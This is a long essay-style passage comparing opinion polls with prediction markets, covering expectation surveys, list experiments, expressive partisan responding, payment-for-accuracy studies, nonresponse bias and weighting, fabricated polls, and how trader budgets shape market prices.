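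Surveys that ask people who they expect to win also had a strong long-run record up to 2012. *Accuracy of Vote Expectation Surveys in Forecasting Elections* (Graefe, 2014) found that the majority had named the next US president correctly in 193 of 217 surveys since 1932. Graefe also used these expectations to forecast vote shares. PollyVote's *US 2024 -> Expectations* gives an updated version of his equation, in which the incumbent party's percentage of the two-party vote is 41.4 + 15.9E, where E is the fraction of respondents who expect it to win. If 60% expect a win, the forecast is 50.9%. Over the last 100 days before each election from 1988 to 2012, his forecasts had 51% less error than ordinary polls and 6% less than prediction markets. Graefe suggests one advantage is that people who are undecided or do not plan to vote can still say who they think will win.

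The method has done worse in later elections. In October 2020, *Asking people in each state who they think will win* (Murr and Lewis-Beck, 2020) combined the answers of 2,352 online respondents across the country and forecast 320 electoral votes for Donald Trump, who won 232. In October 2024, Civiqs' *Most Voters Expect a Close Presidential Election, Decided Quickly* (2024) found that 45% of voters expected Kamala Harris to win and 42% expected Trump to win. A Georgia poll described in *Voters Expect Harris to Win* was further off. Its respondents preferred Trump by 3 points but expected Harris to win by 11, and Trump won both the state and the presidency.

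In Rothschild and Wolfers's second set of polls, from several countries, the better question depended on how far away the election was. Within 90 days of an election, asking people who they expected to win picked the winner 83% of the time, and asking how they intended to vote did so 76% of the time. In polls taken more than 180 days ahead, many of them a year or more, expectations were right only 48% of the time, compared with 63% for intentions. Rothschild and Wolfers could not explain the reversal. One possible reason is that few people have heard their friends discuss an election a year before it. If so, "who will win?" is a poor question to ask about events decades away.

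### Asking about friends and neighbours

Gelman prefers to ask people how their family, friends and neighbours will vote. The question draws on respondents' first-hand knowledge and may yield information about people who refuse to answer polls. In 2016 a University of Southern California poll that asked about social circles correctly called four of five swing states that unexpectedly went to Trump, according to USC Dornsife's *Are these experimental polling questions pointing to a Trump victory?*. Asking the same respondents how they would vote got three right, and averages of other polls got none. But in 2020 answers to the social-circle question also leaned towards Trump, who lost.

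Asking voters about the people around them also did badly in the 2022 congressional elections. Voters interviewed by Marist College, a pollster, split about evenly on how they themselves would vote, but their answers about friends, family and co-workers put the Republicans 12 points ahead, far from the eventual result. Gelman suggests that Republicans may have been more open about their politics, or may have had larger social circles and so come up more often in other people's answers. Pollsters know how to correct a sample with too many graduates, but he had found no established method for correcting a sample of other people's friends.

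The most famous user of this method is a French trader known as Théo, who in 2024 commissioned his own polls asking Americans whom they expected their neighbours to support. He took the results as a sign that ordinary polls were understating Trump's vote, and bet more than $30 million on Trump, according to Strength in Numbers, a polling site. As Hanson's account of markets predicts, the prospect of profit led him to fund new research. But Théo declined to release the polls, saying that his agreement with the pollster required him to keep them private, so other people could see the price move but could not check the evidence behind it. Gelman guesses that Théo got lucky, but credits him with judging correctly what to do with the data.

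### Where a market cannot go

A survey can run in places where betting is illegal. Many European regulators treat prediction markets as gambling, and Vincent reports that a number of them have banned Kalshi and Polymarket or had them block local users. A survey can also cover subjects that attract no traders. Between 66% and 75% of new futures contracts fail because too few people trade them, according to figures Vincent cites. Hanson proposes having a sponsor subsidise such a market, but people would still join only if they thought they knew better than the current price. A pollster can pay people for their time, including those who don't know whether their opinion is unusual.

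Surveys have the greatest advantage over markets on questions with no clear outcome. A contract needs an event that either happens or doesn't by a set date, whereas a survey can offer a scale, ask linked questions or leave space for a written answer. In 1920, a pollster could have asked geologists how plausible they found Wegener's theory of continental drift, what evidence would change their minds, and whether they would defend the theory in front of colleagues. She would have had answers within months, without needing a judge or a deadline. A contract on the theory might have traded at 20 cents, but the price would not have shown why. The written replies might have shown that most geologists were troubled by the lack of any known force that could move a continent, and Wegener would then have known what to work on next. But the pollster could not have rewarded accurate answers, and geologists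 who privately thought Wegener had a point would have had to trust her to keep their names secret.

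## Whether people say what they believe when nothing is at stake

A geologist answering a pollster in 1920 would have gained nothing by being frank about continental drift, and he might have lost standing if his colleagues had found out. Survey researchers call the tendency to give answers that make one look good social desirability bias. People may also distort their answers to help a cause, which researchers call expressive responding. For instance, someone who dislikes the president may say that the economy is in ruins. Advocates of betting tend to think that both habits are common and that having money at stake eliminates them. Political scientists and economists have been testing this for two decades, mostly on American Democrats and Republicans, and the results depend heavily on the subject of the question.

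### Hiding an answer in a count

The usual way to detect embarrassment is a list experiment. Researchers randomly split a sample into two groups. They show one group a few harmless statements and ask each person how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other group sees the same statements plus the sensitive one. Nobody has to reveal a view on any single statement. Because the groups were assigned at random, the difference between their average counts estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement.

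Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, used a list experiment in July 2021 to see whether people who blamed fraud for Donald Trump's defeat in 2020 really believed it. One group saw four statements: "I voted," "I did not know where to vote," "I requested an absentee ballot that never arrived," and "The Green Party came close to winning." A second group saw the same four plus "Joe Biden only won the election due to voter fraud." The first group agreed with 1.173 statements on average and the second with 1.455. The difference is 0.282, so about 28% of the sample agreed that fraud had decided the election. A third group answered the question directly, and roughly 30% of them agreed.

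A list hides people's views only if few of them agree with all or none of its statements, because those counts reveal their answer to each one. Graham and Yair therefore chose statements that are rarely true of the same person, such as having voted and not having known where to vote. Even so, about 10% of the people who saw the long list gave the highest or lowest possible count.

The method is also imprecise. Among Republicans, 55.0% agreed when asked directly, and the list method gave an estimate of 52.7%. Even with more than 2,000 Republicans taking part, the standard error of the difference is 5 points, so the true difference could be anything from about 12 points of exaggeration to 7 points of concealment.

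When polls understate a candidate's support, commentators often blame "shy" voters who hid their choice. *Did Shy Trump Supporters Bias the 2016 Polls?* (Coppock 2017) tested this explanation with a list experiment on 5,290 American adults in September 2016. Support for Trump was 32.5% when people were asked directly and 29.6% in the list experiment, the opposite of what shyness would produce. Shyness may have mattered more in the past. *No More Wilder Effect, Never a Whitman Effect* (Hopkins 2009) compared polls with results in 180 elections for governor or senator between 1989 and 2006. Black candidates did worse than their polls in the early 1990s, but the gap then disappeared.

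Polls can also be wrong because one side's supporters don't answer at all, which a list experiment cannot detect. Asking people about their neighbours, as the trader Théo did in 2024, would avoid the problem of shy respondents, if there were any.

People do seem embarrassed to say what they believe about some other subjects. Heide-Jørgensen (2022) found that conservatives were more likely to endorse progressive taxation in a list experiment, where people report only how many items on a list they agree with, not which ones. But list experiments don't remove all social pressure. Karpowitz and colleagues (2023) ran them in face-to-face interviews and found that the interviewer's race still affected the counts.

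### Cheering for a side

In 2010, 45% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats told the pollster Harris Interactive that Barack Obama was born abroad. The Republicans may have believed it, or they may have enjoyed saying it. To demonstrate that people sometimes say things they can't believe, Schaffner and Luks showed people photographs of the crowds at Obama's inauguration in 2009 and Trump's in 2017 and asked which crowd was larger, a question anyone could answer by looking. Malka and Adelman report in *Expressive Survey Responding* that 15% of Trump voters picked the obviously smaller crowd, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters.

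Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, modelled when a person will cheer. Suppose a Democrat has to choose between two answers, one of which flatters her party. Let p be the probability she gives to the flattering answer being right, c the pleasure she gets from giving it, and I the payment for a correct answer, in units where the satisfaction of being right is worth 1. The flattering answer is then worth (1 + I)p + c to her, and the other answer is worth (1 + I)(1 − p). She gives the flattering answer whenever

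c ≥ (1 + I)(1 − 2p).

Suppose she thinks there is only a 30% chance that the flattering answer is right. If nobody pays her, she gives it anyway as long as c is at least 0.4. If she is paid 1 for a correct answer, c has to be at least 0.8. Among people with her belief, payment therefore changes only the answers of those whose c lies between 0.4 and 0.8. The table shows the threshold for other beliefs.

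| Her probability that the flattering answer is right | Lowest c at which she gives it, unpaid | With I = 1 | With I = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who thinks two answers are equally likely will give the one that flatters her side, however much researchers pay for correct answers, because she expects to earn the same either way. This is a serious limitation for hard questions, on which many people have little idea of the answer. It also applies to bets, since a fan who has no idea who will win expects to lose nothing on average by backing her own team at even odds.

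Bullock and colleagues therefore also considered paying people to say "don't know". In their example, a correct answer pays 1, while "don't know" pays 0.75 and gives 0.5 in satisfaction from being honest, for a total of 1.25. The person who is 50% sure of the flattering answer expects 1 + c from giving it, so she now says "don't know" unless c is more than 0.25.

Bullock and colleagues tested the model twice. In October 2008 they asked 419 Democrats and Republicans about subjects such as casualties in Iraq and the economy under George W. Bush, with 20 seconds for each question. Half the sample got an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate for each correct answer, which made a correct answer worth about 17 cents. The researchers scored every answer from 0 (most flattering to Republicans) to 1 (most flattering to Democrats). On the eight questions where the parties clearly differed, Democrats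 and Republicans who could not win the prize were 11.8% of the scale apart. Among those who could, the gap was 5.3%, or 55% smaller. The researchers also asked two obscure questions, one about the date of Bangladesh's independence, to catch people who looked up the answers. The people who could win the prize did no better on these than the others.

The 2012 experiment used 795 partisans from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Payments of between 10 cents and $1 for each correct answer cut the partisan gap by 60%, from 14.5% of the scale to 5.8%. Another group could also earn a smaller sum for saying "don't know", and their gap was 2.8%, 80% smaller than the unpaid group's. On the change in unemployment under Bush, these gaps are equivalent to 0.9 percentage points among unpaid people, 0.4 among those paid for correct answers and 0.2 among those also paid for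 "don't know".

Nearly half of the answers in this last group were "don't know". The rate was still 46% among people who could earn only a fifth as much for "don't know" as for a correct answer. They answered by moving a slider that covered a fifth of the scale, so a blind guess would have earned just as much on average. Bullock and colleagues infer that these people knew they had almost no idea of the answer.

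### Where payment does less

Tabarrok's evidence that money changes what people say came from experiments like these. Malka and Adelman think the experiments prove much less than people suppose. Most of the questions were not ones the parties were fighting over, and the gaps between the parties' answers were small even without payment, at 9 to 15 points. In 2021 Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar published results on more divisive questions, such as whether scientists agree that people are warming the planet. Without payment, the gaps on most of their questions were between 30 and 50 points, and payment cut them by about a third.

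Another objection is that if paid people were revealing facts they had been hiding, their answers should have become more accurate, but in Bullock and colleagues' experiments they did not. *Less Partisan but No More Competent* reports similar results from four experiments in the United States and Israel that tested how well people could tell a factual statement from an opinion. The public was less partisan than it looks but no better at the task.

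Malka and Adelman also object that Bullock and colleagues gave "don't know" answers the same score for both parties. This narrows the gap between the parties by definition, although some people who answered "don't know" might otherwise have made a sincere guess based on trust in their own party. The objection weakens the 80% figure but not the 55% and 60% figures, because nobody in those groups could answer "don't know".

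Paying people for correct answers worked no better during a crisis that put their own health at risk. In *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment*, Peterson and Iyengar (2022) asked 1,447 partisans five questions about COVID-19 in July 2020, such as whether the official count exaggerated the number of deaths. Before each question, people chose one of five news reports to read. Unpaid Democrats and Republicans were 29 points apart on average. Paying 25 cents per correct answer raised the share of correct answers by 1 point, and paying $1 raised it by 3. Payment also had little effect on which news source people chose.

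When people disagree about who can be trusted to know the facts, paying for correct answers may also encourage them to say what they don't believe. Someone who believes that fraud decided the 2020 election, but expects the researcher to disagree, earns more by giving the researcher's answer. Graham and Yair avoided this problem by offering bets on future events. In late November 2020, 26.6% of Republicans predicted that Trump would be president on 21 January. They were then offered a choice of two tickets in a $100 draw, one valid only if Trump was president that day and the other only if Biden was. The share backing Trump fell by about a fifth, to 20.9%.

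The second bet came in July 2021, when rumours spread that Trump would return to office by the end of August. Of the Republicans who answered without a prize, 14.9% predicted that he would, compared with 14.5% of those choosing a ticket in a $500 draw. Graham and Yair conclude that more than 90% of the people making this prediction were sincere. Some may have been careless, since about 8% of Democrats made the same prediction and had no obvious reason to cheer for it. The stakes were also tiny, since a ticket was worth about 10 cents if each draw had a single prize.

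Graham and Yair also asked some people to set their feelings aside and report what they believed to be true, and the answers about fraud hardly changed. *Telling the truth about believing the lies* (Berinsky, 2017) had found much the same for rumours that Obama is a Muslim. But people who answer sincerely may still be unsure. Those who endorsed the fraud claim split about evenly between people who were confident of it and people who only thought it likely, and a question that offers only "agree" and "disagree" doesn't record that difference.

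In 44 American studies of expressive responding (giving answers that support one's party instead of the answers one believes), 71,000 people gave about 250,000 answers. Democrats and Republicans were 19% of the scale apart when researchers did nothing to discourage expressive responding and 14% apart when they did. Payment reduced the gap the most, by about a third, while asking for honesty reduced it by only about 2 points. Even without payment, the two parties' average answers tended to rise and fall together from question to question, with a correlation of 0.81.

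### Forecasts that nobody can look up

Most of these experiments asked about facts already on record, whereas a bet is usually about the future. Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn’t Cheap*, asked Americans to forecast inflation over the coming year, in September 2024 and again in March 2025, after Trump had replaced Biden. Everyone got a second payment a year later, either a flat $4 or an amount up to $10 that depended on how close their forecast came to actual inflation.

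Among people who were not paid for accuracy, the party that expected higher inflation switched after the presidency changed hands. In September 2024, Republicans expected inflation of 7.3% on average and Democrats 2.1%. In March 2025, Democrats expected 14.9% and Republicans expected prices to fall by 1.6%. Among those paid for accuracy that March, the averages were 6.3% for Democrats and −0.6% for Republicans. Rholes and Wabitsch measured the gap by how far, on average, one party's forecasts would have to move to match the other's. Payment cut this distance by 75% before the election and by 66% after it, so they concluded that most of the disagreement was cheap talk, meaning statements that carry no penalty for being false.

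The median forecasts were closer together. In March 2025 the median unpaid Democrat expected 5.0% and the median unpaid Republican 1.8%. Among those who were paid, the medians were 4.0% and 2.0%, so this gap was a little over a third smaller. Much of the 66% therefore came from people who had given extreme figures. Some of them may have been protesting against the president, but others may have typed a number without thinking.

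Matthew Graham, Yair's co-author, ran a similar test in April and May 2025 and found almost no effect. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) reports that more than 2,800 adults predicted growth, unemployment and inflation figures that the government had not yet released. Some could win $2 for a correct prediction. Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations without the bonus and 0.38 with it, and the difference between these two gaps was not statistically significant.

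Both experiments recruited people through the website Prolific, within weeks of each other. The results may differ because Graham asked about the next official figures while Rholes and Wabitsch asked about the whole year ahead, or because a few wild answers can greatly shift an average of inflation forecasts. Allcott and colleagues got mixed results from a single survey in April 2020. According to Malka and Adelman, payment did not narrow the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' forecasts of COVID-19 cases, but greatly narrowed the gap in their forecasts of Trump's approval rating.

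Some partisan disagreement persists even among professional forecasters. Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert matched economists in a Wall Street Journal survey to their political affiliations (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, 2025). Under Republican presidents, Republican economists forecast growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher than Democratic economists did, and their forecasts were less accurate. The economists showed no such bias on inflation or unemployment. Since they had reputations to protect, some of the bias on growth was probably sincere.

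### Lying, or answering without much thought

Researchers disagree about whether paying people for correct answers makes them more honest or makes them think harder. A Republican asked in 2024 whether unemployment had risen under Biden might have known that it had fallen but said that it had risen, to express disapproval. Or he might not have known, and guessed that it had risen because he thought Biden was doing a bad job. In the second case, the offer of a dollar for a correct answer might have led him to think a little longer and remember that every shop in town was hiring. Payment would have changed his answer in both cases, but he would have been lying only in the first.

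There is good evidence that some people lie. After Republican politicians had attacked voting by mail, Shino, Smith and Uribe (2022) asked registered voters in Florida how they usually voted. Many Republicans who had usually voted by mail, according to official records, said they usually voted in person. Some may have forgotten how they voted, but Schaffner and Luks's respondents did not have to rely on memory, because they were asked about photographs in front of them.

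Other evidence suggests that payment mostly makes people take more care. Drobot, Puzzello and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing Inflation Expectations*, found that payment increased effort, reduced disagreement by a third and closed the gap between men's and women's forecasts. Women usually report higher expected inflation than men, and they have no obvious partisan reason to do so. Rholes and Wabitsch found that people gave fewer round numbers when paid. They argue that the effect of payment must come from partisanship because it was strongest among supporters of whichever party was out of power. But people who guess from a general sense that things are going badly would also give more pessimistic forecasts when the other party is in power, so the pattern fits either partisanship or a lack of care.

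Comparisons between payment and simple requests for accuracy are also inconclusive. In one experiment by Prior, Sood and Khanna, described by Malka and Adelman, payment reduced partisan bias from 9.9% to 3.8%, and asking people to be accurate reduced it to 3.4%. Neither had any effect when the researchers reminded people that the figures were from Bush's presidency. Both explanations also predict that strong partisans would change their answers more than weak ones, but the 44 studies did not clearly show this.

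Graham's 2025 experiment tried to separate the explanations more directly. People who could win a bonus spent longer on the questions and were more likely to look things up than those who couldn't, so the money increased effort. But when he asked participants to write down their thoughts before answering, both groups wrote much the same things, and the partisan gap barely changed.

If people lie when they aren't paid for correct answers, their paid answers are closer to what they believe. If they are guessing on the basis of mood, they may vote on the same basis, and their unpaid answers may better predict how they will behave. In Bullock and colleagues' 2008 experiment, a given difference in unpaid answers went with a 22-point difference in the chance of voting for Obama, and the same difference in paid answers went with a 13-point difference. Malka and Adelman take this as a sign that payment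 makes answers less like real political behaviour. They also cite Robbett and Matthews, who paid everyone for correct answers. Democrats and Republicans were about 5 points apart when each person's own answer decided the payment, and about 13 points apart when the payment depended on a majority vote.

AI researchers' forecasts are a clear example of answers made up on the spot by people with no party to cheer for. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Some were asked when unaided machines would outperform people at every task, and others when every occupation could be fully automated. The combined forecast gave an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but of full automation of every occupation only by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so anyone who expects machines to be better at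 every task by 2047 should expect every occupation to be automatable by then too. A similar survey in 2016 put the two dates 45 and about 120 years away.

These dates are now mainly of historical interest, but the effect of the wording still matters. Few of the researchers can have had a settled date in mind before they were asked. Offering them money would have given them a reason to think harder, but they would still have been answering two different questions. A survey can at least ask both versions and publish both results.

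Another way to improve polls is to ask about subjects that people have not learned to use to show support for their party. *Economic evaluations and partisan faultfinding* argues that measures that are not yet strongly political are better guides to how people are doing. In Graham's 2025 experiment, answers about how the economy was doing were also more stable over time than guesses at official statistics.

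### An experiment that would separate the effects

Existing experiments don't show how much stakes matter on questions whose answers nobody can look up, because payment makes lying expensive, encourages effort, and sometimes rewards people for guessing what the researcher thinks, all at the same time. Khanna and Sood separated the first two effects by mentioning the payment only after people had read the question. This works only once per person, because after that people expect to be paid.

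A better experiment would ask several thousand people for the probabilities of events due to be settled within a few months, some of them political and some not. Nobody would be paid for the first answer. The researchers would then divide people at random into four groups and ask again:

| Group | What happens before the second answer | What a change would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Nothing | Answers drift on their own |
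| Think | Two minutes to list reasons on both sides, no payment | The first answer was careless |
| Pay | An offer of payment for accuracy, with ten seconds to answer | The first answer was insincere |
| Both | Two minutes to list reasons, then the offer of payment | Thought and money each add something |

If the "think" group moved as far as the "both" group, pollsters could get most of the benefit of betting by asking people to slow down. If only the groups offered money moved, the advocates of betting would be right that people answer more sincerely when money is at stake. The researchers should also vary the payment from a few cents to perhaps $100, because the two experiments that varied it offered at most $1 per answer and did not show convincingly that larger sums do more.

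Payment should depend on the Brier score, so that someone with no idea can say 50% instead of picking a side. After the events, the researchers could check whether the revised answers were closer to the truth as well as to each other. They would need large groups, because Graham could not rule out a small effect with 2,800 people.

The same people could also answer a few questions that will not be settled for decades, such as when every occupation could be automated. The researchers could not pay for accuracy on these in any reasonable time, but they could check whether two minutes of thought changed the answers. They could also check whether the people who had backed down on the short-term questions when offered money gave the most extreme answers about the distant future.

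## Whose beliefs a poll or a price counts

Paying people for accuracy can make them more careful or more honest, but it can't reveal what people who never take part believe. Most people ignore pollsters, and most never trade on a prediction market. Pollsters can try to correct for the people they miss, but exchanges don't, and they also give some traders thousands of times more influence than others.

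### Why a bigger sample doesn't cure nonresponse

Suppose a country is split evenly between Democrats and Republicans. If a pollster picks 1,000 voters at random and all of them answer, she will still usually get slightly too many of one party by chance. This chance difference is called random sampling error. Its typical size is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share and n is the number of people. With p at 0.5 and n at 1,000, that is 1.6 percentage points, and about 95% of such samples fall within twice that distance of the truth. Newspapers print the doubled figure, about 3 points, as the margin of error. The pollster needs four times as many people to halve it.

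Response rates are often around 1%. Suppose a country is evenly split between Democrats and Republicans, and 1.0% of Democrats and 0.9% of Republicans answer a poll. The pollster gets ten Democrats for every nine Republicans and reports a split of 52.6% to 47.4%, a Democratic lead of about 5 points. The table shows the effect of this nonresponse bias as the sample grows.

| People who answer | Democratic share she should expect | Margin of error | Range she would report |
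|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.6% | ±3.1 | 49.5% to 55.7% |
| 10,000 | 52.6% | ±1.0 | 51.7% to 53.6% |
| 60,000 | 52.6% | ±0.4 | 52.2% to 53.0% |

With 1,000 answers, the range still includes the true figure of 50%. With 60,000, the range is far from 50%, so the extra interviews have only made her more confident in a wrong answer.

The Cooperative Election Study is a real American academic survey with about 60,000 respondents. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) analyses it with a measure devised by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng. The measure is the correlation, across the whole population, between answering the survey and supporting a candidate. For Trump voters it was −0.0030 in 2024 and −0.0045 in 2016, although the survey's organisers had matched their sample to the adult population. Even correlations this small can matter, since the one in the made-up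 example above is only about 0.005.

A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR 2022) found that national polls in the last two weeks of the 2020 campaign overstated Joe Biden's lead over Donald Trump by 3.9 points on average. Polls from the final three days were off by about as much. If voters had been switching to Trump at the last minute, those later polls should have been closer to the result.

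Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls*, want pollsters to publish a "total margin of error" that allows for nonresponse as well as chance. This margin can be very wide. If 1% of people answer, split evenly, and the pollster assumes nothing about the other 99%, the true share could be anywhere from 0.5% to 99.5%. Those extremes are implausible, but a narrower range requires some assumption about the people who didn't answer. Michael Bailey, a political scientist, said in an interview with the Niskanen Center that polls are always vulnerable to nonresponse but not always biased by it, and that some with response rates below 1% do fine.

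### Weighting, and what it assumes

Pollsters usually correct for uneven response by weighting. Suppose the last election was a tie, but 52.6% of a poll's sample say they voted Democratic. The pollster can count each of those people as 0.95 of a person and each Republican voter as 1.055, so that the two groups count equally. This fixes the problem if the Republicans who answered think like the Republicans who didn't. If the missing ones are, say, angrier about immigration, the weighted poll will still understate that anger.

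According to Croucher, almost 70% of national polls weighted by party or past vote by 2024. Pew had weighted its panel by party since 2014. It added past vote in June 2025 because its polls had underestimated Trump's support again. Pew Research Center's *Why and how we're weighting surveys for past presidential vote* reports that the change moved 182 of 184 estimates by a point or less. This weighting helps most when nonresponse keeps skewing polls toward the same party. Before 2016 it usually didn't, so correcting for one election's error could easily have made the next election's error worse.

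Weighting by past vote also relies on people's memories. Suppose a sample is perfectly balanced, with 50 voters for last time's winner and 50 for the loser, but two of the loser's voters now say they backed the winner. The pollster sees 52 and 48 and adjusts them to 50 and 50. If everyone votes as they did last time, the race is tied, but her poll shows last time's loser almost 4 points ahead. Pew reduces this problem by asking most panel members soon after each election how they voted, and by checking official records to see whether they voted at all. In an Australian poll described in *How weighting by past vote can improve estimates of voting intentions*, researchers found 21% support for Labor when they weighted by the past vote people had reported in 2017, and 24% when they used the vote people recalled in 2019.

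Party loyalty is an even more awkward target because it can change between elections. Strength In Numbers' *Democrats' edge in midterms polling depends on how pollsters weight by party* (2026) describes a pollster that uses a three-year average of Pew's figures. If people really are leaving a party, a target based on older data hides some of the change the poll is supposed to measure.

### Missing voters and missing turnout

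Gelman told Croucher that in the three years when Trump ran for president, the polls leaned too far towards the Democrats, typically by two or three points, but that they were nearly right in the 2018 and 2022 midterms. His tentative explanation is that surveys struggle to reach occasional voters, who have leaned Republican in recent presidential elections. Fewer of them vote in midterms, so leaving them out skews the polls less. A preprint, *Measuring and incorporating resentment origins of non-response bias in polling data* (2026), similarly argues that people who avoid polls tend to favour right-wing nationalist candidates.

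Gelman's account suggests the 2026 polls should have been accurate, but they missed by about 5 points, this time understating the Democrats. Chance can't explain a miss that large, since the average included more than 20 polls, and the combined sampling error of 20 polls of 1,000 people each is well under a point (Kellner 2026, *Where America's pollsters got the mid-terms wrong*).

Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, blames the polls' errors on turnout models, which pollsters use to estimate which respondents will vote. In his own poll, the people who said they would definitely vote had backed Kamala Harris over Trump by 5.2 points in 2024, close to the margin of about 5 points among people who actually voted in 2026. They favoured Democrats for the House by 15.2 points, and the likely result was 14. So his sample contained roughly the right people,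 and the models that relied most on past voting seem to have been the least accurate. This check would miss some kinds of nonresponse, such as a shortage of Trump voters who had switched sides, but his poll found slightly more of these switchers than a large survey of actual voters did.

Kellner thinks pollsters reached the wrong young people. Polls that published an age breakdown showed Democrats about 20 points ahead among under-30s, but a New York Times analysis of 25,000 voters put the lead at 41. He also thinks the polls understated the shift to the Democrats among black, Hispanic and Asian voters. The two explanations could overlap, since a turnout model that discounted young and minority Democrats would produce some of the same gaps. Morris's findings also fit part of Gelman's account. Trump won the 2024 electorate by about 1.5 points, so for a 2026 electorate to have preferred Harris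 by 5, many Republicans must have stayed at home.

Pollsters who survey what adults believe don't have to predict who will vote, which removes one source of error. But pollsters learned that they were missing Trump voters only by comparing their polls with election results. If people who refuse surveys have unusual views on continental drift or machine consciousness, pollsters have no such results to reveal the error.

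### Volunteers, bots and invented polls

Many polls no longer start from a random sample. In an opt-in poll, people join after seeing an internet advertisement or a social media post. Courthouse News reports that far more organisations now use this method than live calls to strangers. No formula gives the sampling error for people who chose to take part, so the pollster has to rely on weighting.

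Novus' *Reflections from AAPOR 2026* (2026) reports that, at a polling conference that year, Jon Krosnick of Stanford argued that weighting bad data makes it worse, and Gary Langer, a veteran pollster, showed how fraudulent respondents and automated programs corrupt opt-in panels. One much-discussed case was a YouGov finding about churchgoing among young people, which the company had to retract. Novus is a polling firm that campaigns against opt-in panels, so it isn't a neutral source. Bailey says that some polls that recruited respondents through internet advertisements have done well.

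Fake or careless answers distort a poll most when the belief it measures is rare. If 4% of respondents click at random on a yes-or-no question, about 2% of the sample will endorse a belief even if nobody holds it. An error that size hardly matters in a race between two candidates with 45% each, but it can double the apparent size of a group that makes up 2% of the public.

In 2026 two organisations were found to have made up polls. Median Strategies, which had published figures on races including the Los Angeles mayoral primary, admitted in August that it had invented polls as a "social experiment". AAPOR (2026) condemned it and advised journalists to ask pollsters about their methods. The second organisation, Wedgewood Polls, had answers to such questions. *'It's Misinformation'* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that Wedgewood told the New York Times how it drew its samples, weighted its results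 and raised its money, and that the newspaper added its numbers to its averages. The aggregator FiftyPlusOne asked similar questions and independently confirmed that one of the people named had worked in polling. According to *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data* (Radcliffe, Morris and Burton, 2026), Wedgewood also sent the aggregator a file of fake raw data. Wedgewood confessed on 20 October, after FiftyPlusOne had investigated its numbers.

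These polls may have changed a race. Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan Democrat, said that donations to her primary campaign "dried up" after a Wedgewood poll in late June put her support in single digits. She later withdrew. Inventing a poll costs almost nothing, whereas someone who wants to push a market price to a false level has to buy contracts from traders who expect to profit by selling them.

### Whose money sets a price

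The best information on who trades in prediction markets comes from Intrade, an Irish exchange that has since closed. *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) uses data on every trade in Intrade's market on the 2012 US presidential election, almost 300,000 transactions by 6,300 accounts. The accounts were anonymous, but Rothschild and Sethi note that traders in such markets are mostly young and male, and that many can't vote in the elections they bet on.

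They also trade very unequal amounts. The 63 largest accounts, 1% of the total, made 67% of the volume. The largest account's trades hardly expressed an opinion, because they came from a computer program that sold contracts on every candidate whenever the combined price exceeded the $10 that the winning contract would pay. The account made about $62,000 while risking less than $10,000.

The second-biggest trader bet on Mitt Romney and against Barack Obama, and held nearly everything to the end. A poll would have counted this person once, but in the last two weeks the trader supplied a third of all the money on Romney and lost almost $4 million, according to Undark. Over the whole campaign the trader lost $6.9 million.

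Of the accounts that traded in Obama or Romney, 87% never switched sides, and another 7% nearly always bet the same way. The other 6%, with 15% of the volume, moved back and forth with little preference for either candidate, as one might expect of people who follow the evidence. Rothschild and Sethi suspect that wishful thinking explains the one-sided betting. Another possible explanation is that people with fixed views about the campaign interpret each new poll differently.

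Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) note in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* that much of the evidence for accurate prices comes from markets that capped what each person could risk, such as PredictIt, where the limit was $3,500 per market. Exchanges have since allowed larger bets. Shortly before the 2024 election, Kalshi said it could handle single trades of up to $100 million.

### From a price to an average belief

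Even if all traders had the same amount of money, the price might not match their average belief. Manski assumes that traders spend their whole budgets and care only about expected gain. Under these assumptions, when the price is 60 cents, 60% of the money must be on "yes". If budgets are equal, 60% of the traders must therefore think the probability is above 60%.

If the price is 0.60, and 60% of traders put the event's probability above that and the rest put it below, their average belief depends on how far above or below the price they are. It is lowest if the 60% are only just above the price and the rest think the event impossible, which gives 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.36. It is highest if the 60% are certain the event will happen and the rest are only just below the price, which gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.84. In general, if a share p of traders are above a price of p, the average can lie anywhere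 between p² and 2p − p².

| Price | Lowest possible average belief | Highest possible average belief |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 20 cents | 4% | 36% |
| 50 cents | 25% | 75% |
| 60 cents | 36% | 84% |
| 95 cents | 90.25% | 99.75% |

A price near 0 or 1 gives quite a good estimate of the traders' average belief, but a price near the middle gives hardly any information about it. The price also doesn't show whether the traders agree. At 50 cents, they could all think the event about as likely as not, or half could be sure it will happen and half sure it won't. Manski adds that the result still holds if people move their beliefs part of the way towards the price. If the price is 60 cents, somebody who started above 60% stays above it.

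Unequal budgets can move the price further from what most traders believe. Suppose nine traders with $100 each believe that an event has an 80% chance, and a tenth with $900 believes it has a 20% chance. If they all bet their whole budgets, half of the money is on each side and the price is 50 cents, although nine out of ten traders think the chance is 80%.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied in 2006 that the price usually stays close to the average belief, because people who dislike risk don't spend everything they have on a small disagreement. The simplest case is a trader who values money logarithmically, meaning that doubling her wealth feels equally good however rich she is. If her wealth is w, her belief is q and the price is p, she does best to buy w(q − p) / (p(1 − p)) contracts, where a negative number means buying "no". With $1,000 and a belief of 70%, she buys about 417 contracts at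 60 cents and spends $250. With a belief of 61%, she buys about 42 and spends $25.

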